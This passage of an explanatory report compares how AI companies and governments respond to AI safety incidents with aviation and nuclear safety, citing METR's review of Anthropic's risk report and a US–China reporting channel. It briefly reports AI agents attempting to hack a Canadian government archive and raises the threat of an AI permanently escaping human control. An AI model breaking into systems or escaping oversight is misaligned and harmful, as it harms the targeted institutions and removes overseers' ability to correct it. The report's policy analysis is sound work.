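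Even the companies' own warnings may come late. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a public document in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher.

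### Where the comparison with older industries fails

AI has few leading developers, which should make the response faster. Anthropic reported its three incidents nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it later built its simulations using details that OpenAI had shared. United Airlines, by contrast, had warned only its own pilots before the 1974 TWA crash near Dulles. If a handful of AI companies agree on a safety measure, they can apply it to most of the leading models without waiting for a law.

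The small number of developers also has a drawback, because those companies control most of the evidence, whereas an airline can't keep a crash site to itself. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removal means that Congress and the public have to rely on METR's judgment.

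A company can also fix every copy of a model on its own servers at once, whereas the terrain warnings ordered in 2000 didn't reach every airliner until 2005. Much AI safety work therefore resembles a shared design improvement, which doesn't need spending to grow faster than the industry. However, people who have already downloaded a model's weights can keep using the old version. Quick fixes may also tempt companies to take more risks. Hatz describes a theoretical study of technology races in which safety investment sometimes increases the danger, because it encourages earlier use of immature systems.

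*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020), a study of what AI could learn from aviation, identified two other differences. AI developers release new versions much faster than aircraft makers do, and machine learning models are harder to understand than ordinary software. With faster releases, a fix reaches users sooner but may not work on the next model. The difficulty of understanding models slows the response, since investigators can't find a cause by inspecting a model as they can by inspecting a broken part.

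Writing two years before ChatGPT, Hunt was interested in a measured approach that starts with less critical uses (Gupta, 2020, *Research summary*). That advice is hard to follow now because companies sell general-purpose models for thousands of uses at once.

Nobody knows AI's exposure, meaning how many times AI agents have had a chance to break into something, and this probably slows the response most. Aviation officials can divide crashes by flights, but AI has no comparable public count. The known incidents might be most of those that have happened or a small fraction. According to Ortutay, the research group Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government archive on May 28 and June 9, but it didn't tell the government until September 28. The attempts apparently failed, and Transluce couldn't confidently say whose agents they were.

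The harm from AI may also be irreversible. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, and the remaining aircraft could still be fixed. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, there would be no similar chance to correct the problem. This is a strong reason to act early, but it doesn't make governments act faster, because the most convincing evidence would arrive too late to use.

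Rivalry between countries also slows action on safety. Airlines and utilities could pay for safety without worrying that a foreign military would get ahead. After the Second World War, governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the plan collapsed as the Cold War began. Hatz also summarizes research on nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and its rivals, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust because each side risked revealing secrets. A channel for reporting AI incidents requires much less trust, which may be why the United States and China could agree on one within about two months of the Hugging Face attack.
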